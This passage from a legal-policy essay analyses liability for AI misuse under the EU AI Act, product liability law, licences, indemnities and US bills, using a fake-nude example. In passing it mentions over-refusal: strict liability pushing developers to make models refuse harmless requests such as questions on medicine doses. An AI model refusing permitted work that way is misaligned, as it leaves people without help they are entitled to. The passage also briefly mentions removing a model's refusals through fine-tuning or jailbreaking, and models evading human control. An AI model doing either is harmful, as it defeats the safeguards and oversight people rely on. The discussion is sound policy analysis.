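A recruitment agency does the third if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's maker is then no longer the provider of that version, but it must give the agency technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. The maker does not have these duties if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

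The article does little for the cartoon studio or the classmate, because an ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system and the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

### One third of the original training

General-purpose models have a separate rule. Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning (further training on new data) can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify how much modification this takes. The European Commission (2025) therefore proposed a test in guidelines that July. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

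The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced. If A trained its model with just over that amount, a modifier reaches the threshold for modifiers at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Change to A's model | Operations | Share of original training | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large retraining | 4 × 10²⁴ | 40 percent | Yes |
| Retraining on the scale of *Thomson* | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 percent | No |
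| Adapter of the classmate | About 10¹⁷ | 0.000001 percent | No |

The middle row uses a real figure from *Thomson* (2026), which describes a project that retrained existing models. The larger model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. The adapter figure assumes 15 minutes on a graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The uploader would have to train about 37 million such adapters to match the threshold.

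The threshold depends on the compute used to train the original model, so the *Thomson* retraining would exceed it if the original model had needed only 10²⁴ operations. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold is equal to the compute needed to train about 370,000 adapters.

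A business that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. It must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the business must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of its version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on talks with companies.

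Below the threshold, it is less clear who is responsible. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for compliance even when someone else modifies the model, unless the modifier sells it under its own name. An open-weight developer could therefore be responsible for changes it has never seen. If B fine-tunes a closed model through A's API, A may count as the modifier, because the Commission considers who controls the weights.

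### Small changes with large effects

A compute threshold measures how much computation went into a change, but the risk of misuse depends on what the change does. A 40 percent retraining that improves the model's Polish exceeds the threshold, while the adapter that generates images of the classmate and a short training run that removes the model's refusals do not.

The Commission's compute threshold is still sensible for the duties it was meant to govern. Publishing a data summary would burden hobbyists, and a summary listing twenty photographs of the classmate would not protect her. The EU ban on systems that make sexual images without consent applies regardless of compute. But the threshold is a poor guide to who should answer for misuse. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument that the Act puts duties on developers but leaves accountability for harm during deployment largely unresolved.

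One alternative is to sort changes by kind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats light fine-tuning and system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, as insubstantial. The proposal treats extensive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. This would cover the person who removes a model's refusals. It might not cover the adapter, which is a light adjustment by most technical measures, and it would not cover B if B turned a general model into an undressing app with a few lines of instructions.

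### Modification in product liability law

The AI Act determines who owes duties to regulators, but liability law determines whether a modifier must compensate the classmate. Two newer texts address that question without counting computing operations.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A deployer who substantially modifies a system would be liable as if it were the developer. The change must be deliberate and alter the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change, but could still be liable for careless design.

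Much therefore depends on what A could anticipate. If A publishes an image model knowing that people train adapters on photographs of real people, it can hardly claim that the classmate's adapter was unforeseeable, so it loses this defence. The uploader, however, benefits, because a change that A anticipated is not a "substantial modification". The bill also makes a deployer liable for intentionally misusing a system contrary to its intended use, and its definition of "deployer" includes people who use AI privately, so Student D could be liable. It covers reputational injury and emotional distress as well, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a negligence claim by the classmate.

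The AI LEAD Act, written by Senators Durbin and Hawley, does not appear to have become law. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists no action after the bill's introduction on 29 September 2025. As of early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted.

The second text is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's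 risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

That test suits misuse better than a compute threshold, because removing a safeguard increases the risk however little training it takes. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects a hobbyist who shares an adapter. It also covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so the classmate could not claim compensation for humiliation alone.

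### Acceptable-use policies

Contracts can bind people whom these rules miss, provided those people have agreed to the terms. An acceptable-use policy lists what users may not do with a model, and becomes binding as part of the developer's terms of service or licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's had 46 and the start-up Writer's had 14. Twenty-one policies explicitly mentioned harm to children or child abuse material. The other nine may still have prohibited it through a general ban on illegal use, since Klyman counted only explicit wording.

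Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced these policies. Enforcement is difficult, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers who test models for weaknesses. At the time, neither the AI Act nor US companies' voluntary commitments required developers to enforce their policies, whereas Chinese rules required providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who broke the law. The EU has since moved closer to the Chinese position on one subject. Its ban on non-consensual sexual images requires providers to correct misuse they discover.

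Newer terms also give app makers specific tasks, such as running the filters that Black Forest Labs requires. A specific task is more useful than a promise to obey the law, because the model's developer can test the app with a few prompts to see whether the filter works. xAI, by contrast, has used its terms mainly in court, after the harm had occurred.

According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires a model's provider to give its acceptable-use policy to businesses that build systems on the model, though many open-source providers are exempt. B can then hardly claim not to know what A forbids. If B buys access through a cloud company, however, A's custom contract with that company may change A's usual restrictions. Klyman could not establish how far such contracts did so.

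For high-risk systems, the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to existing sample clauses, which could help a small app maker with little power to negotiate with a large developer.

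A contract term occasionally changes who owes the statutory duty itself. Suppose A supplies its model to B outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If B puts the model into an app for EU customers anyway, the European Commission considers B, not A, to be the model's provider.

### Licences for open models

An open-weight developer has no user accounts to close, so it puts its restrictions in the licence. Developers often reuse one another's licences. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which includes an acceptable-use policy.

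A developer can lose its open-source exemption under the AI Act if its licence restricts use of the model. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires special permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. But the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights, so A could probably forbid sexual images of people who have not consented and keep the exemption.

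A standard open-source licence is permanent, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2. Gagnon and colleagues propose a "Modifiable" licence that would let a developer add restrictions later, require everyone to move to a newer version, or withdraw permission altogether. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all similar users alike and allow time to comply. In their example, a developer releases a model that analyses how people move, to prevent workplace accidents, and then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use for everyone and gives users 30 days to stop.

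Such a licence would work against B, which has customers and a business address and could be sued if it carried on. It would do little against D, who already has the file and is unlikely to check whether the licence has changed. Gagnon and colleagues themselves doubt that licence files alone would pass a change on to everyone downstream.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or losses. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers who faced copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools, as long as they had used the built-in filters and were not trying to infringe.

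A promise from A to B with similar exclusions would cover accidents much better than misuse. If D types "princess" and gets Disney's Elsa, A should pay. If B has switched off the copyright filter, or its "Snow queen" button names Elsa in the prompt, B has to pay. These exclusions make sense because they leave the cost with the business that chose the risk. But B should not treat the promise as insurance against misuse by its users, and a promise limited to copyright would not cover the classmate's claim.

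B can also promise to reimburse A for claims that B's users cause. That promise is worth no more than B's assets, and a company that only builds an app around someone else's model may have few.

### What the terms do to a victim's claim

The classmate hasn't agreed to anyone's terms, so a clause that makes D "solely responsible" for his pictures may settle responsibility between D and A, but it cannot take away her claim against A. She usually can't enforce A's ban on fake nudes herself either, because outsiders can rarely sue on a contract unless the parties meant to give them that right. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

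The proposed AI LEAD Act would also limit which terms developers can enforce, even against people who accepted them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* explains that clauses would be unenforceable if they waived rights, ruled out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limited liability. That would weaken attempts such as xAI's to choose the court through terms of service.

A ban on misuse can still matter as evidence. Against a claim of inducement it helps A only a little, as it did LimeWire's distributor, because A can easily write a ban and still display a gallery of Elsa pictures. A ban that A never enforces is weak evidence of A's real purpose. A ban carries more weight if A acts on it, as Cox did by warning and suspending customers.

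For vicarious liability, the ban matters less than the clause that lets A suspend users. With a closed model, even that clause adds little to the control A already has through its servers. An open-weight licence is weak evidence of control, because A has no practical way to enforce it against users like D.

The ban may hurt A most in a negligence case. A developer that specifically forbids fake nudes has foreseen that people will try to make them. Courts should not give this too much weight, or developers will write vaguer policies. Any competent developer would also have foreseen the misuse, since such bans commonly cover sexual and abusive content. But if A listed the misuse in its terms and installed no filter against it, A would struggle to persuade a jury that D's request was unexpected.

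## Who should bear the duty

Contracts and existing law often put the cost of misuse on a business that could not have prevented it cheaply, or on one that cannot pay. A legislature writing new rules could start by asking who can prevent the harm at the least cost. Scholars of accident law and copyright studied that question long before AI image generators existed.

### Cost avoiders and gatekeepers

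The classic answer comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, of avoiding them, and of running the legal system. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can reduce that total most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that a court should decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party then pays for the harm and chooses its own precautions. This test is simpler for courts than Learned Hand's formula, which requires them to decide whether a particular precaution was worth its price.

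Taken literally, the principle always points to student D, who could prevent the picture with no effort by not asking for it. The principle is useful only if we also ask whether the threat of liability will change what D does.

Reinier Kraakman addressed the cases in which it will not. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he studied people such as accountants and lawyers, who can prevent a client's wrong by refusing to help. He thought the law should make them responsible only under four conditions:

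1. The wrong is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

An app that digitally undresses people in photos meets the first two conditions easily. The third is harder to meet with AI, because a user whom one app refuses can try another.

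William Landes and Douglas Lichtman applied similar economics to copyright in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2003). They argued that the case for holding a supplier liable is stronger when infringement does more harm, when suing one supplier instead of many users saves more money, and when the supplier can cheaply change the product without hampering lawful use. The case is weaker when the lawful uses are more valuable. All four factors are matters of degree, whereas under *Cox* a copyright owner must fit the supplier into one of two categories.

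### Three precautions, alone and combined

Suppose deployer B's app runs on developer A's model and lets users load adapters from platform C. In a year, the app's users make 1,000 sexual images of people without their consent. A can check prompts and images on its servers, B can check uploaded photographs and close accounts, and C can refuse adapters made to depict people without their consent. The number is invented, and the example does not account for the effects of blocking lawful images.

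| Who acts | Yearly cost | Pictures stopped | Cost plus remaining harm, at $1,000 a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| A | $60,000 | 600 | $460,000 |
| B | $35,000 | 700 | $335,000 |
| C | $50,000 | 250 | $800,000 |
| A and B | $95,000 | 800 | $295,000 |
| A and C | $110,000 | 750 | $360,000 |
| B and C | $85,000 | 900 | $185,000 |
| All three | $145,000 | 950 | $195,000 |

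If only one party had the duty, B would be the cheapest choice, at $50 for each picture stopped, but 300 pictures would remain. C would be the worst choice alone, but it is the best one to add to B because it catches adapters that B's check misses, whereas A and B mostly catch the same obvious requests. Once B and C have acted, A's check stops only 50 more pictures, at $1,200 each.

The best combination also changes with the harm. If a fake nude does $5,000 of harm, all three should act.

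### The user alone

D knows whether the classmate consented, which a filter can't determine as reliably. Punishing only D also leaves the tool intact for everyone else. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply because its model taught well. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would probably limit what the model teaches.

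Liability may not deter D if he doesn't expect to be caught. If victims identify one such user in a hundred and D has only $2,000, he would pay an average of $20, even if the judgment were for $100,000. A prison sentence may deter him more, but the police would still have to find him. Holding only the user responsible makes little sense for an undressing app, but it does make sense for the programming tutor, which has valuable lawful uses and whose lessons look the same whatever the pupil intends.

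### Mainly the deployer

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach to applications built for particular needs rather than to the underlying models. B decides what its app is for and deals with its users, and in the example it could take the cheapest precaution. Ramakrishnan supports part of this view with the case of a university that carelessly retrains a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, the university should answer for it, but the developer should not unless it had reason to expect carelessness. But he calls it indefensible to say that developers should never answer for misuse they could foresee.

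A rule that places the duty only on the deployer also favours deployers with no assets to lose. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can set up an app wrapper, take subscriptions for a year and close it when the first claim arrives. B also sees only its own customers. When it closes D's account, D can upload the same photograph to another wrapper that uses the same model, and only A could notice.

### Mainly the developer

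A's main advantage is scale. Suppose A supplies ten apps like B's, and its check costs $60,000 however many apps it covers. That check would stop 6,000 pictures, at $10 each. If each app ran its own check, together they would stop 7,000 but cost $350,000, or $50 each. A is now the cheapest avoider, and its check also covers apps whose operators are insolvent, anonymous or abroad.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that AI is a foundation for other activities, like electricity or the telephone network, and that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence. He argues that nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything buyers later did with their intelligence.

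This argument is persuasive against making A pay for whatever its model makes possible, but much less so against requiring A to refuse requests it can recognise as misuse. A phone company carries a fraudster's words without listening to them, whereas A's servers receive the classmate's photograph and generate the nude image.

Ramakrishnan argues that developers should be liable for harm caused by their carelessness, but not for harm that occurs despite their care. A developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to society, he reasons, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would make the model refuse too often, for example when a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only when answering was unjustified.

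He also points out that liability can discourage companies from testing their models, whichever liability rule applies. Suppose A tests whether its model will undress real people and finds that it sometimes does. The results help a victim prove that the model can cause this harm, and they also show that A knew, which can lead to punitive damages. A can point to the tests as proof of care, but a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to run them, or not to write down what it finds. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of fault would still increase what juries award.

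Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the gap matters more in AI because the companies hold so much of the expertise and evidence. The argument is strongest for risks that nobody yet understands, such as models that evade human control, and weaker for fake nudes, which every developer already knows about and an outsider can test for with a few prompts.

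Legislatures could partly correct the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a case and had failed to look for the harm, disclose it or hire independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance, with outsiders checking their work. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law instead, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

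### Joint liability for all

The law can also hold several businesses responsible for the same picture. Under separate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, which can then claim contributions from the others. The difference matters most when one business can't pay, because its share falls on the victim under separate liability and on the other businesses under joint and several liability.

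Suppose the classmate's loss is $100,000, D has disappeared and B is insolvent. A court finds all three companies at fault and assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to B, 30 percent to A and 10 percent to C.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | The classmate is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $30,000 | $0 | $10,000 | A loss of $60,000 |
| Joint and several, with A paying first and recovering only C's own share | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 | No unpaid loss |
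| Joint and several, with B's share divided between A and C in proportion | $75,000 | $0 | $25,000 | No unpaid loss |

Joint liability protects the injured person, who had no say in choosing B. It also gives A a reason to ask, before supplying B, whether B has a filter and insurance. If each were liable only for its own share, A would lose nothing when B turned out to have no assets.

The objection to joint liability is that A pays up to $90,000 for 30 percent of the fault. Claimants will look for a rich company and then for something it did wrong. Ball cites Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic would be the easiest company for an American victim to sue, however small its part in the harm. If the solvent defendant is instead a volunteer-run host, bearing 10 percent of the fault could bankrupt it. Many US states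 have restricted joint liability for such reasons.

Dividing B's share in proportion makes the result less harsh. A legislature could also limit joint liability to companies that knew what B's app was for, so a developer whose only mistake was a mediocre filter would not be jointly liable. Neither rule makes A pay if it took reasonable care.

Copyright law could borrow from tort law too. Tushnet's conference notes summarise a paper in which Mark McKenna, Laura Heymann and Alfred Yen argue that tort law rarely makes people pay purely for someone else's wrong, and that most defendants are liable for their own contribution. A landlord who carelessly exposes a tenant to assault is liable for negligence, not for the assault, and owes no punitive damages even though the attacker acted deliberately. The same distinction would let a court hold someone responsible for carelessly releasing an AI model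 without treating them as an infringer, who may owe $150,000 for each work.

### A shield in return for certified precautions

Ball himself proposes that developers prove their care before anything goes wrong, rather than afterwards as is usual. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to join one of these bodies and submit to yearly audits. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over users' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

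Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the immunity of every developer it had certified. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that tolerates carelessness in their competitors.

The plan has several advantages. Specialists would set the standards instead of juries, and a developer would no longer have to fear that a careful test would become evidence in an ordinary negligence case. That would ease part of Ramakrishnan's problem, though a test showing a serious danger that A then ignored could still help prove recklessness. The immunity would also cover a developer that monitors its users closely, so it would lose less by keeping control over them.

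The weakness of Ball's plan is that it can leave the victim to bear most of her loss. In the insolvency example, if A is certified and each defendant owes only its own share, the classmate collects $10,000 from C and bears the other $90,000 herself. Ball criticises the tort system because only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But his plan has no similar fund to pay the injured.

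The immunity also covers more than the audits do. Ball wants certifiers to focus on physical injury and property loss, yet a certified developer would be protected against all tort claims over misuse, including claims for humiliation. He says if certifiers assessed algorithmic bias, developers should get matching protection from civil rights claims. By the same logic, A should not be immune from claims over fake nudes unless someone has tested whether its model produces them. Statutory claims would survive, so the studio could probably still sue for copyright infringement while the classmate lost her negligence claim.

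Ball also describes weaker versions. Certification could create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, or the immunity could end above a threshold such as $500 million in damage. The presumption seems better, because the classmate could overcome it by showing that A's filter failed to block requests that competitors routinely refuse, and A would still gain something from the audit.

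### Proposals in Congress and the states

The US government has proposed a broader shield that does not require certification. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws against developers, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

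It is unclear how these two provisions fit together. If the classmate sues A over a missing filter, A will argue that she wants to penalise it for D's conduct, and she will reply that she is suing over A's own design. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) examines that boundary. The law firm Alston & Bird is also unsure what the provision would override. Negligence law has a good chance of surviving as a general law because it applies to everyone. California's AB 621 is more vulnerable because it can penalise a developer for continuing to supply an undressing service.

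The shield also works differently from Section 230. The law firm Proskauer points out that it would limit the penalties state law can impose for other people's unlawful conduct. It covers only developers, so B and C would remain exposed, and in practice the duty would move towards deployers and users.

Members of Congress have taken up parts of the plan. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a market of independent verifiers. The advocacy group Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty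 of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

In the states, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, has promoted the exchange of certification for legal protection, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains. The results so far are modest:

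- **California:** the legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. It would set up a system for approving independent verifiers.
- **Connecticut:** the legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom.
- **Ohio:** a draft would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court, according to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing.
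- **Virginia:** lawmakers only ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*.

Illinois considered the most direct limit on developers' liability, SB 3444. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the thresholds, which include death or serious injury to 100 people and $1 billion in property damage. The classmate's claim falls far below these thresholds, so the bill would not affect her.

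OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reports that SB 3261 would make developers liable if their model caused a child severe emotional distress, for which negligence law often gives no compensation. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to a panel on AI and social media in February. None of the state AI laws that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed as enacted by 3 August appears to shield developers from liability.

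### Open weights as the hard case

Every position so far works best when someone can refuse D's request. If D runs an open-weight model locally, no one can, so Kraakman's third condition fails. The policy question is then what imposing duties on closed services achieves if D can use something else.

Refusals by closed models can delay attackers' access to the newest abilities until downloadable models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A six-month delay is useful if the developer of a closed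 model lets software companies use it to find and repair weaknesses in their products before attackers have an equally capable model. After that, the closed model's refusals protect much less.

For fake nudes, there is no delay, because people have been making them with open image models for years. Duties on closed services can still reduce the number of pictures. If 1,000 people are refused and only 100 of them go on to install a model and find an adapter, the refusals have stopped the other 900. Most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos probably would not have set up a model at home instead. But the refusal does not protect the classmate if D is one of the 100.

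A legislature could place a duty on the open-weight developer before release. Ball warns that any liability for open models would amount to strict liability, since a developer could always have kept the model closed and guarded it better. A court could avoid that result by comparing an open model only with other open models, but it would then never consider whether the developer should have published the model at all. Ramakrishnan would let a jury consider that decision. He points out that victims often cannot prove which model a criminal ran at home, so fear of lawsuits can encourage developers to release models openly unless careless release itself counts against them.

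He also thinks the case for open release could grow stronger, because once many attackers have strong hacking models, publishing another may help defenders more than it helps attackers.

A national rule cannot stop people from downloading models released in other countries. If American law made open release too risky for Amazon, users could still download Kimi, a Chinese model, and the United States would lose some domestic research without keeping the capability from anyone. Duties on businesses that run open models for customers, or host adapters that generate likenesses of real people, are easier to enforce because those businesses need customers, servers and payments. These duties don't restrict someone who already has the files, so only laws against misuse by the user apply to that person.

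### Harm that money cannot repair

Copyright rules tolerate a good deal of infringing material getting past a filter, because a studio can sue over an infringing birthday card or sell a licence for it. A test based on a product's lawful uses suits that situation. But a model that answers a billion harmless questions and helps one person make a biological weapon also passes that test easily, even though the weapon may matter more than all the harmless answers combined.

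Damages also deter less as the harm grows beyond what a company can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the company everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it some reason, because it might avoid liability by showing that it took care. Under either rule, the company could not pay the victims $5 trillion.

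This suggests that the Illinois shield covers the wrong harms. SB 3444 would have removed liability for catastrophes and kept it for smaller harms, while Ball's version with a threshold does the opposite. A defender of SB 3444 could reply that lawsuits are a poor tool against catastrophe, but that is a good argument for requiring precautions in advance, with inspection and the power to stop a release, which are much stronger safeguards than a published safety report.

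The classmate's case lies between the birthday card and the weapon. Compensating her would not bankrupt A, so the prospect of paying can influence what A does. But payment cannot take the picture back, and she would never have sold a licence for it. Landes and Lichtman's factors still apply, but the harm is much larger and there is far less lawful use to protect. They therefore favour a duty to prevent the picture, as in the EU ban, alongside a right to compensation. Applying the same duty to every cartoon character would be a mistake, because companies would have to inspect millions of harmless pictures to protect a few licence fees.
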